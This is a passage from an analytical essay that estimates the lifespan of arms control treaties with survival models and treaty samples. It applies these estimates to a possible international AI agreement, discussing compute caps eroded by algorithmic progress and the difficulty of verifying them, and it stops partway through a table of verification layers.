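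That may be slightly optimistic. A government that dislikes a treaty has less reason to withdraw when it can wait for the treaty to expire, so New START might well have ended in a withdrawal if its term had been longer.

A treaty with a fixed term must also be renewed each time its term ends. With 15-year terms, that means six renewals in a century. If each had a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of all six succeeding would be 53 percent, and the risk of withdrawal would reduce the chance of the treaty lasting a century to about 12 percent. The actual renewal rate has been lower than 90 percent, since fixed-term treaties have reached a scheduled end date five times (SALT I in 1977, the NPT in 1995, START I in 2009, and New START in 2021 and 2026) and the parties extended them only twice, in 1995 and 2021.

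### Does a treaty become safer with age?

The calculation so far has ignored the possibility that old treaties are less likely to end than new ones. This seems plausible, if only because the fragile ones have already lapsed.

If half of a group of 100 treaties have a hazard rate of 1 percent a year and the other half have a rate of 10 percent, the average rate at the start is 5.5 percent. After 30 years, about 37 of the sturdy treaties remain but only two or three of the fragile ones, so the average rate among the survivors has fallen to 1.6 percent, even though no treaty has become stronger. Someone who could not tell the two kinds apart would still be right to trust a 30-year-old treaty more than a new one.

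Ord works out what this implies for a single thing whose hazard rate is constant but unknown. Suppose that every rate between zero and some maximum K is equally likely. The chance of surviving to time t is then the average of all the possible survival curves, which is

S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt)) / (Kt).

Once Kt is large, the exponential term is negligible and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt). So for something that has already lasted T years, the chance of lasting at least t more is S(T + t)/S(T), or approximately

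T / (T + t).

This is a version of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last much longer. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote, set in Lindy's Deli in New York, about predicting how long a comedian's career would last. Under the formula, something that has lasted ten years has an even chance of lasting another ten, and the same holds for any other length of time.

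For the NPT, T is 56.8 years. The Lindy method gives the treaty an even chance of lasting another 57 years, a 36 percent chance of lasting another century and a 5 percent chance of lasting another thousand years. The constant rate of 2.3 percent gave about 10 percent for a century and roughly one in seven billion for a thousand years. The two methods nearly agree for the next year, because the Lindy hazard rate is now about 1/T, or 1.8 percent, but that rate keeps falling as the treaty gets older.

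### Gott's rule and the dogs

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula from a different argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He had first tried the idea in 1969 on a visit to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. If nothing was special about the moment of his visit, he had an even chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's life, and so the Wall had an even chance of lasting between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years after his visit, within that range.

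The same reasoning gives a 95 percent chance that something will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. Gott tested this on the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his article appeared. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) reports that the prediction had been right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one undecided. This is less impressive than it looks, because the range is so wide. For the NPT, it runs from 17 months to 2,200 years from now.

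The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's argument proves much less than Gott claims. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, agrees that in a large group of people or treaties, about half will be in the first half of their lives. But this does not mean that each has an even chance of doubling its present age, and an 80-year-old person clearly does not. In 1999 Caves found six colleagues' dogs that were over ten years old, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age at the time. Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, none having reached twice its 1999 age.

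Gott replied that the formula works for a dog picked at random, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. This is a problem for applying the formula to the NPT, which is the oldest of the four treaties and attracts attention partly because it has outlived the others.

Caves shows that the formula is valid for something of known age only if, before learning the age, one thought the probability that it would last T years in total was proportional to 1/T². This assumption has no typical lifespan built into it. Ord's assumption leads to the same distribution, because a survival curve proportional to 1/T implies lifespans distributed as 1/T². Caves and Ord therefore agree more than they first appear to. The formula is reasonable for someone who knows almost nothing about how long such things last.

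Caves argues that we know more about most human institutions than their age. New START, for example, was ten years old when the parties extended it in February 2021. The age formula gave it an even chance of lasting another ten years, but its text allowed only five. Gott accepts that better information gives better predictions. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the formula gave him between three and 4,953 more days in office. Gott added the election rules and the fates of earlier presidents, which narrowed the range to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton served another 2,795.

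The NPT has had no end date since 1995, so it suits the formula better than New START did. But Caves also notes that watching how something develops usually helps more than any general rule about lifespans. A member of the Iranian parliament who wants to know whether the treaty will survive the next few years would learn more from the debate over leaving it than from its age. Euronews judged in November 2026 that the American midterm elections had made another full-scale attack on Iran less likely for the time being, but the formula doesn't account for such news.

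### When is the Lindy estimate justified?

Ord finds the Lindy estimate good when the hazard rate changes slowly and its size is very uncertain. If the risk to the NPT grows in proportion to its age, but nobody knows how steeply, its chance of lasting another century is about 13 percent, the square of the simple Lindy figure. A treaty can therefore be weakening while its survival still gives observers reason to expect it to last longer.

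The estimate can also err in the other direction. Ord discusses a model suggested by the writer Nassim Taleb, in which a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random and the thing ends when its robustness falls too low. This is a reasonable description of political support for a treaty. Under this model, the NPT would have an even chance of lasting another 170 years and about a 60 percent chance of lasting another century. It might even belong to a group of treaties that practically never lapse. Chiba and colleagues' model of civil wars includes a similar group of countries that are effectively immune to them. One surviving treaty is far too little evidence to choose between these possibilities.

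The Lindy effect persists over long periods only if the true hazard rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. If wars, changes of government and new weapons keep every treaty's hazard rate at or above 0.5 percent a year, the chance of lasting a thousand years is at most 0.7 percent, whatever the treaty's age, compared with the 5 percent that the simple formula gives the NPT.

Nor should anyone apply the formula to the NPT without considering the treaties that lapsed. Suppose that all four share one unknown hazard rate, and that at the outset every possible rate was equally likely. Combining this with N treaty-years and d lapses gives a new treaty the following chance of lasting t years:

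(N / (N + t))^(d + 1).

With the NPT alone, N is 56.8 and d is zero, which gives the Lindy formula again. With all four treaties, N is 132.6 and d is three, and the chance of lasting a century is 11 percent, almost the same as with a constant rate of 2.3 percent. The chance of lasting a thousand years is about one in 5,300. This is over a million times higher than with the constant rate, because this formula allows for the possibility that the true hazard rate is much lower than 2.3 percent.

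The choice between 11 and 36 percent as the NPT's chance of lasting another century therefore depends mainly on whether the three lapsed treaties are relevant to it. The Lindy formula doesn't work for a new AI agreement, because on the first day the agreement's age would be zero and the formula would absurdly give it no chance of lasting any time at all. Gott similarly advises against using his rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see a special moment. The only evidence about how long a new treaty will last is the record of other treaties and whatever its own parties and terms suggest.

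### What would a 90 percent chance require?

For a 90 percent chance of lasting t years at a constant rate, h must be no more than −ln(0.9)/t, or 0.105/t.

| Goal | Highest hazard rate per year | Half-life in years | How far below the four-treaty estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of lasting 100 years | 0.105% | 660 | 21 times |
| 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years | 0.0105% | 6,600 | 215 times |

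Both rates lie well below the 95 percent interval for the four treaties. If the true rate had been 0.105 percent, the chance of three or more lapses in 132.6 treaty-years would have been about one in 2,400. The more generous count, with a single American-Russian regime, does not exclude the century goal, since the chance of a lapse in 110 years would have been 11 percent at the rate that goal requires. At the rate required for the thousand-year goal, it would have been about 1 percent.

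It would also be extremely hard to show that a regime had met either standard. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.105 percent, one would need about 2,800 treaty-years without a lapse. Under the Lindy formula, a regime would have to be 900 years old to have a 90 percent chance of lasting another hundred, and 9,000 years old to have the same chance of lasting another thousand.

A regime could do better if the risk fell quickly enough. *Survival Strategies* (2008) considers a yearly risk that shrinks by a constant proportion each year. The total risk is then finite even over infinite time, so there is some chance of surviving forever. A regime that began with the four-treaty rate of 2.3 percent a year would have a 90 percent chance of never lapsing if that rate fell by about 21 percent every year. By the regime's fifteenth year, the rate would be below 0.1 percent. The ABM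 Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START all lapsed after reaching their fifteenth year.

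## Do larger samples of treaties and institutions say the same?

The 2.3 percent yearly risk of lapse comes from the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, New START and the NPT. These are the limits people tend to think of first, which is a poor way to choose a sample, so the risk for arms control in general could be higher or lower. In most wider samples, treaties and institutions appear to lapse less often. But limits on the main forces of rival great powers have lapsed about as fast outside the original four treaties as within them.

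### Ten more limits

| Agreement | What it covers | Entered into force | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush-Bagot Agreement | American and British warships on the Great Lakes and Lake Champlain | 1817 | In force |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Battleships and aircraft carriers of five naval powers | 1923 | Ended in 1936, after Japan gave notice |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 1961 | In force |
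| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | 1963 | In force |
| Outer Space Treaty | Nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon | 1967 | In force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | All biological weapons | 1975 | In force |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) | Tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons | 1992 | Russia left in 2023 and NATO members suspended it |
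| Chemical Weapons Convention | All chemical weapons | 1997 | In force |
| Landmine convention | Antipersonnel mines | 1999 | In force, but five members left in 2025 and 2026 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights over other members' territory | 2002 | In force without the United States (left in 2020) and Russia (left in 2021) |

These ten agreements have been in force for a combined total of about 571 years. Three have lapsed, if we count the CFE Treaty and Open Skies, which lost their purpose when Russia and the United States were no longer bound to each other. That is a lapse rate of 0.5 percent a year, which implies a 59 percent chance of lasting a century. Rush-Bagot accounts for 210 of the years, and without it the chance falls to 44 percent.

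The average combines treaties that differed sharply in how long they lasted. The Washington Naval Treaty and the CFE Treaty, like the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START, capped the main forces of rival great powers. The first two lasted a combined 44 years, which gives a hazard rate of 4.5 percent a year, close to the 4.0 percent for the other three. The half-life for all five was about 17 years. At that rate, a limit has less than a 2 percent chance of lasting a century.

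Seven of the ten agreements are still fully in force, after a combined 507 years. Most of them forbid things that few states wanted. Nobody had much use for a military base in Antarctica. A nuclear weapon in orbit is harder to control than a missile in a silo, and no better at destroying a city. The Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground tests legal, so the superpowers kept developing new warheads. President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before negotiators finished the convention that bans them.

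Rush-Bagot mattered to both sides at first because the United States and Britain had just fought a war on the lakes. In November 1864, after Confederate raiders had attacked from Canada, the United States gave the required six months' notice that it would leave, but it withdrew the notice the following March. The agreement has lasted longer than the rivalry it was meant to calm, and its naval limits probably deserve little credit for the peace between the United States and Canada today.

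The Chemical Weapons Convention is harder to square with this explanation. Its members declared about 70,000 tons of chemical weapons and destroyed them under inspection, finishing in 2023. Protective suits could largely defeat these weapons, so armies may no longer have valued them. But it's easy to conclude that nobody really wanted a weapon after they have given it up, so a fair test would need a measure of how much each government wanted chemical weapons when it signed. Not every member has obeyed the convention, either. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons.

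The landmine convention comes closer to a test, because demand for mines changed while it was in force. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on December 27, 2025, and Finland and Poland followed on January 10 and February 20, 2026. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it as their reason for leaving. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the convention has no provision for suspension. The United States, Russia and China never joined. More than 150 states remain bound, so by the usual count the convention has not lapsed. But most of the countries that expect to fight a large land war in Europe are now outside it or ignoring it.

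### In force and ignored

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official documents. It then secretly expanded its biological weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program only in 1992, 17 years after the convention entered into force.

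The convention therefore had no working life as a restraint on the Soviet Union in those years, though they all count toward its formal life. It has no inspectors. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that major powers blocked an attempt to add a verification system in 2001.

This lack of checking is common. Wan and colleagues sorted 128 arms control treaties, dating from 1817 to 2021, by whether they provide for independent inspectors, require members to report on themselves, or only let members raise concerns. Nearly 40 percent have no oversight at all. Governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Large samples of treaties can therefore show much more about how long limits stay in force than about how long governments obey them.

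### European limits between rivals

Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, collected 22 agreements since the First World War in which European rivals accepted binding limits on their conventional forces. He counted the United States as a European power because of its part in the continent's security. He scored each agreement's success from 0 to 1, based on how long it lasted, whether it was still being carried out, and whether the parties went to war and why. Thirteen scored 1, five partly succeeded and four failed.

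Ordinary statistics would be of little use with only 22 cases, so Lippert looked for combinations of four conditions that regularly go with success or failure. The conditions are rivalry between great powers, limits on a country's total forces, limits on forces in a particular area, and delegation, which means handing some of the monitoring or enforcement to an outside body.

Four agreements capped the total forces of rival great powers without delegation or a demilitarized area: the London naval treaties of the 1930s (which he treats as one case), the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, the INF Treaty and the CFE Treaty. None was a full success. The London treaties and the Anglo-German agreement each scored zero, the CFE Treaty scored 0.4 and the INF Treaty scored 0.6.

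Rival great powers had much more success with agreements about particular places. The treaty on Svalbard (1920) and the convention on the Åland Islands (1921) keep military forces off islands in northern Europe, and the Montreux Convention (1936) restricts warships in the Turkish Straits. All three are still in force. But Lippert thinks great powers are unlikely to settle a rivalry this way, because they compete over far more than a few islands and straits.

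Lippert also lists the current status of a slightly larger set of 29 agreements. One never entered into force, and ten of the other 28 are still in force. Of the nine agreements in the main sample that capped a country's total forces, only two are still in force. One binds the former enemies in the Yugoslav wars, none of them a great power. The other is the 1990 settlement that allowed Germany to reunify, which limits German forces but not those of the other signatories.

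These results fit the pattern in the ten famous limits, but they aren't strong independent support for it. Two of the four failing agreements collapsed as the Second World War approached, and the INF and CFE treaties collapsed because relations between Russia and the West worsened. Lippert's success scores also involve judgment. He counts the controls that members of the Western European Union accepted on their own arms in 1954 as a complete success, even though they have ended. That is reasonable, since nobody in Western Europe needed them any longer, but it means his scores don't measure duration alone.

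The agreements on Kosovo (1999), Georgia (2008) and eastern Ukraine (2015) match on all four conditions, but he scores the first two as successes and the third as a failure, so the conditions leave out a lot. His explanation is that Russia could accept the outcome in Kosovo and Georgia but saw losing influence over Ukraine as a threat to its core security.

Delegation seems to help. Neither combination Lippert links to failure includes it, and most of the successful agreements had it. But great powers seldom let outsiders police their main forces, so it is hard to tell whether delegation makes agreements last or whether states delegate only when the stakes are low enough.

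### Thousands of routine agreements

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) used a far larger sample to ask whether treaties approved by the Senate last longer than executive agreements, which are international agreements that a president makes without the Senate's two-thirds vote, usually on authority Congress gave in advance.

Nyarko used the State Department's annual list of treaties in force to follow all 7,966 listed agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012. He counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the list, and as censored, like the NPT, if it was still listed at the end of the study. About 20 percent ended, after 7.3 years on average, and the average agreement was observed for about 15 years. These figures imply a hazard rate of roughly 1.3 percent a year, a little over half the rate for the four treaties.

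Only 5 percent of the agreements were treaties in the American sense, and they lasted much longer than the rest. The difference remained after Nyarko allowed for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed and the president's support in the Senate. He estimated that a typical agreement had a 15 percent chance of ending within the study's roughly thirty years if it was a treaty and a 50 percent chance if it was an executive agreement. He thinks treaties last longer because winning a Senate vote takes a lot of political effort, so presidents attempt it only for promises they are serious about.

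A 15 percent chance of ending in thirty years is about 0.5 percent a year. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START, all approved by the Senate, ended at about seven times that rate. But most of the sample covers subjects other than arms control, such as taxes, extradition and the return of stolen vehicles, and only 1 percent of its defense agreements are treaties. A government has little reason to bother leaving an agreement on stolen vehicles, even if it dislikes it.

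In *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, the legal scholar Edward Swaine doubts that time in force measures how reliable a promise is. He points out that the State Department's list does not record why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, the other side may have withdrawn, or both may have replaced the agreement with a better one, so the list makes agreements look less reliable than they are. The list also includes "zombie pacts" that nobody has formally ended but that no longer matter, which makes agreements look more reliable than they are.

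### How alliances end

Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, did record why agreements ended. They studied 304 bilateral military alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 and followed them until 2001.

Of these alliances, 105 ended because a member broke the terms or renounced the alliance early, and 75 because the allies replaced their main obligations with new ones. Another 47 ran to their scheduled end, 33 ended when a member lost its independence to someone other than its ally, and 44 were censored. Those that ended had lasted 9.3 years on average. Those that ran to their scheduled end were the shortest-lived group, so a short duration does not show that a member broke the terms.

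Alliances join friends against a common threat, whereas arms control joins rivals, so the average of 9.3 years is weak evidence about how long limits on weapons last. Leeds and Savun's findings on why alliances end early are more interesting. If either ally's share of world power had changed by more than 10 percent since the alliance began, the yearly risk of an early end was 88 percent higher. A significant change in either ally's political institutions raised the risk by 53 percent. A large fall in the outside threat raised it by 62 percent, though this result depended on the threshold they chose for a large fall.

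Similar changes preceded the end of the treaties on strategic weapons. The Soviet Union collapsed before the United States left the ABM Treaty, and China's rise helped undermine the INF Treaty and New START. Great powers cannot expect to go a century without changes of this size.

The design of an alliance mattered too. Members were less likely to break an alliance that also covered trade or other nonmilitary matters, presumably because they had more to lose. Alliances with a fixed term were much more likely to be renegotiated. Leeds and Savun had expected formal ratification to make violation less likely, but it did not. Nyarko's result about Senate approval may therefore not apply to other countries, or to promises about war.

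### The deaths of international organizations

An AI agreement would probably need a permanent body to run inspections, so it also matters how long international organizations last. States founded 561 intergovernmental organizations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 (39 percent) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within two decades. Many did not exactly fail, since 61 had a successor that took over at least some of their work and another 40 merged with or were absorbed by another organization.

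Of the 24 organizations founded before 1900, 11 (46 percent) were still operating in 2015, after two world wars. This is rare direct evidence of how many institutions last a century, but it is hardly representative of arms control. Scientific and technical organizations tend to last longest. If organizations with a successor count as survivors, security organizations have the highest death rate, because usually nothing replaces them. Worldwide organizations are much less likely to shut down than regional ones.

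Larger and more important organizations also seem more likely to survive. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that states dissolve major organizations at considerably lower rates than minor ones, with only 21 such deaths since 1815. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* concludes from withdrawals between 1815 and 2014 that one member's exit generally doesn't affect an organization's survival, although the danger grows with the share of members that leave. Organizations tended to survive even when a region's dominant power left, often because the other members made reforms and the dominant power came back.

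This is encouraging for an organization with many members, but survival is a modest goal. An AI agency could keep its headquarters, budget and most of its members after the state with the most advanced AI had left. Treaties also usually allow members to leave. Nyarko cites research by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who found withdrawal provisions in 70 percent of a random sample from the United Nations' treaty collection.

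### The treaties that are missing

All these samples omit limits that never took effect. NATO and the Warsaw Pact held talks in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 on cutting their forces in Central Europe, but never agreed on a treaty. In 1999 the parties to the CFE Treaty signed a new version to adapt it to the end of the Warsaw Pact, but it never entered into force. Neither effort produced a treaty in force whose duration could be counted, so neither affects any average.

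Fear of AI might push governments into an agreement they would otherwise have rejected. Such an agreement might be more fragile than any in the samples, because its members would have more to gain by leaving. It might also be sturdier, if the fear lasted. We can't tell which from the treaties on record, because few of them began that way.

The sample is also biased toward treaties that people remember. People remember Rush-Bagot because it is still in force after two centuries. Far fewer have heard of the 1902 agreement between Argentina and Chile to limit their navies, which lasted only five years. If many such limits have been forgotten, the 0.5 percent rate for the ten famous ones is too low, although a treaty can also become famous by collapsing.

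A list that officials compile year by year, like the one Nyarko used, avoids most of this problem because nobody chooses the agreements for their later fame. But most entries have little in common with a limit on dangerous weapons, and the list leaves out secret agreements. No large sample of close comparisons exists, so the evidence has to come from a few close comparisons or many loose ones, which have different weaknesses.

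Recent agreements also distort a simple count of successes and failures because they have had little time to fail. Lippert acknowledges that some of his successes may count as successes only because they are new.

The evidence for a difference between great-power limits and the rest comes from only a handful of lapses, many involving the same countries. It is still enough to suggest that the long lives of the Antarctic Treaty and Rush-Bagot are a poor guide to how long a limit would last on something the strongest states badly want.

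### How long may officials count on an institution?

In 1985 American regulators adopted a rule, still in force, that limits how far plans for nuclear waste disposal can rely on institutions. Some of this waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements*, operators should maintain "active institutional controls" at a disposal site for as long as is practicable. But when they assess whether the waste will stay isolated, they may not count on these controls for more than 100 years after disposal.

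The Code of Federal Regulations defines active controls broadly, to include controlling access to the site, maintaining and repairing it, cleaning up leaks, and monitoring the disposal system's performance. So an operator cannot argue that a leak in 2200 would be harmless because someone would notice and fix it. The rock and the engineered barriers have to contain the waste without human intervention.

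The rule exempts sites that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates, but the commission's own rule for less radioactive waste uses the same figure. *Institutional requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids relying on institutional controls for more than 100 years after the owner takes control of the site.

Regulators trust warning markers, records and other passive measures for somewhat longer, because these work without anyone running them. *Passive institutional controls*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the operator of the government's waste repository in New Mexico to assume that such measures make people less likely to dig into the waste, but for no more than several hundred years. The operator may never assume that they remove the danger entirely.

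The stated purpose of the 100-year limit is to provide confidence in long-term compliance, not to forecast that the government will have disappeared by then. The accompanying guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations commits the federal government to keeping ownership of the sites. The safety calculation leaves out any protection from guards after 100 years, so it still holds if they have gone, and the site is safer than calculated if they remain.

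Regulators chose one hundred years as a round number, without deriving it from data on how long institutions last. The comparison is still useful, because they would not count on guards at a waste site for a second century, and guarding a site is easier than keeping an arms control treaty alive. A site needs only one government, which gains no advantage over a rival by withdrawing the guards, while a treaty between great powers depends on governments that may each see an advantage in leaving.

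## Would an AI agreement fail for the same reasons, or could AI make it last longer?

Limits on the main forces of rival great powers have had a half-life of about 17 years. An AI agreement would face similar odds only if it could fail for the same reasons. Five causes of failure recur: a rising power outside the agreement, technology the drafters had not provided for, cheating that the parties could not settle, a change of government, and disputes over other matters. Most of these would threaten an AI agreement at least as much as a missile treaty. The best reasons to expect an AI agreement to last longer are that advanced AI depends on scarce chips and that a government that cheated might endanger itself.

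### Powers outside the agreement

The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START each bound two countries, and each ended partly because of countries that had never joined. An AI agreement could begin with the countries that matter most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2023 article in which Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison describe China as the only AI superpower besides the United States. But the ABM Treaty also began with the two countries that mattered most, and North Korea and Iran became a concern only decades later.

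Outsiders could catch up faster in AI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of industry statistics updated in November 2026, a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. A country with enough money, electricity and chips could therefore become a serious rival to the members within a few years.

The members could try to withhold the chips. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and they depend on machines from a few suppliers, above all ASML in the Netherlands. The United States had no such hold over China's missile program. The closest precedent is controls on nuclear exports, which helped uphold the NPT. This advantage may not last decades, though, because American export controls have given China a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

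### A cap that weakens every year

A cap on training would limit computing power, or "compute", measured in arithmetic operations. This would indirectly limit what a model can do, but better algorithms and training data keep letting developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess, from early 2026, that the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of ten each year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

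Suppose that a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations to train with the methods available when an agreement enters into force, and that the agreement caps every training run at 10²⁵. The cap then has a safety margin of 100. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, a margin of M lasts for

ln M / ln g

years. At Epoch AI's best guess, the margin of 100 is gone after two years. From then on, a developer could train the dangerous system without breaking the rules.

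Other estimates differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply a factor of roughly 3 or 4 a year. One of them comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured how fast the cost of using openly available models fell and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. It therefore concerns running models rather than training them. At the other end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a factor of 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025, and forecast about 20 for the following year. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for a treaty to halt the development of the most advanced AI.)

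| Yearly factor | Where the rate comes from | A margin of 100 lasts | A margin of 10,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 3 | Lower published estimates | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 20 | MIRI's forecast | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

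Even the slowest of these rates uses up a margin of 10,000 in less than the 15 years New START lasted. Nuclear limits did not have this problem, because 1,550 warheads could destroy about as much in 2026 as in 2011.

A cap might weaken more slowly than these figures imply, because it would hold back some of the progress they measure. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements work this way, developers get the full benefit only if they keep training larger models, which a cap would prevent. But the experiment used very small models, so the pattern may not hold at the scale of a realistic cap.

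Developers also save compute by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities for 3 percent of the compute. Developers couldn't copy a dangerous system this way if an agreement kept everyone from building it. MIRI's figure measures how fast developers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached, so it probably overstates how fast a cap would weaken. But AI systems that automate AI research could speed up the search for better methods, and Epoch AI finds the evidence inconclusive on how far this could go.

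A tenfold reduction each year also can't continue for as long as the old treaties lasted. Over 15 years it would reduce 10²⁷ operations to 10¹², which a phone can perform in about a second. Progress will presumably slow well before then, but perhaps not soon enough to help.

Negotiators could let a technical body lower the cap every year without a new treaty. This would be stronger than the ABM Treaty's Agreed Statement D, under which both governments had to accept each new limit. But to keep its original tenfold margin, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁵ to 10²⁰ operations within five years. It would then cover work that universities and small companies do today. The agreement would have to become more intrusive every year to stay as strict as it was at the start.

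The pace of AI progress also makes an agreement harder to write in the first place. Negotiators took about three years to complete the NPT. At Epoch AI's best-guess rate, the compute required for a given capability would fall by a factor of 1,000 in that time, so a compute cap that was sensible when talks began could be useless when they ended. Capabilities are also rising faster than before. Since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training.

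### Why catching cheaters is expensive

States rarely limit their arms because the monitoring that would expose cheating can also expose military secrets, according to Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They model a bargain between a state that might arm and a rival that watches it. If the rival must rely on its own intelligence, the bargain is possible only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

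Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value that the agreement creates, all of which the rival could offer as a reward for compliance. G is the gain from arming successfully, k is the cost of trying, and δ is slightly less than 1 because the future counts for less than the present. The left side is a cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

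Suppose δ is close to 1, k is negligible and secret arming has a 5 percent chance of success in each period. If success is worth twice as much as the agreement, a 5 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If success is worth ten times as much, the chance of detection must be about 47 percent. If it is worth more than twenty times as much, even certain detection isn't enough, because the cheater might succeed before the rival can respond.

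Admitting inspectors makes a state's cheating easier to detect, but the inspectors may also learn where its forces are weak. If this shifts the balance of power too far, one side will do better without the agreement. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the arms talks between the world wars. Battleships were enormous and took years to build, so spies could monitor the limits on them. Limits on air forces would have required inspections, because a factory for civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how low its military stocks were.

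In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later devised a sensor for the gate of a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

A large AI data center, like a battleship, would be hard for a government to build unnoticed. The largest one known, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the biggest sites draw close to a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes. But what the chips are doing is easier to hide, like the work inside the aircraft factory, since the same building could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

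### Is AI in the "dead zone"?

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why some technologies with both civilian and military uses are easier to limit than others. They consider how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used. Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widespread fall into what they call a "dead zone" for arms control.

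They tested this on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. Five of the cases fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only agreement covering any of these was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so governments could let inspectors into a plant without revealing much about their armies.

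AI looks like a clear example of a technology in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control it will face insurmountable problems. Their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) rejects an "IAEA for AI" for the same reason.

The conclusion is too strong for a cap on training. Their argument is mainly about separating military from civilian AI, but a cap that applied to every large training run would not require inspectors to know what a model was for. Inspectors would still need to know how much compute each run used, which might reveal commercial or military secrets, so the cap would solve only half of the problem. The test also left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, and the 2025 chapter places AI in this group. Vaynman and Volpe say that nobody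 has agreed to limit such technologies, but they add that states had little to gain from doing so, which may not be true of AI.

However, a cap that covers civilian models would threaten more civilian business than limits on missiles ever did. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the AI company Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Companies that invest on this scale expect to sell what they build.

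Vaynman and Volpe suggest a narrower arrangement, an "AI cartel" in which the leading states and companies would agree to keep military AI recognizable, for example by requiring it to run on separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. This could last longer than a cap because its members would give up less, but it would not stop anyone from training a more dangerous model.

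### Six ways to check a limit

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more optimistic about inspection. They say the parties must confirm both that each government's declared use of AI chips is truthful and within the rules, and that nobody is using large numbers of chips in secret. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle accomplish both tasks on its own.

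| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of what they have done | Needs secure new designs, and states may distrust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted check the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
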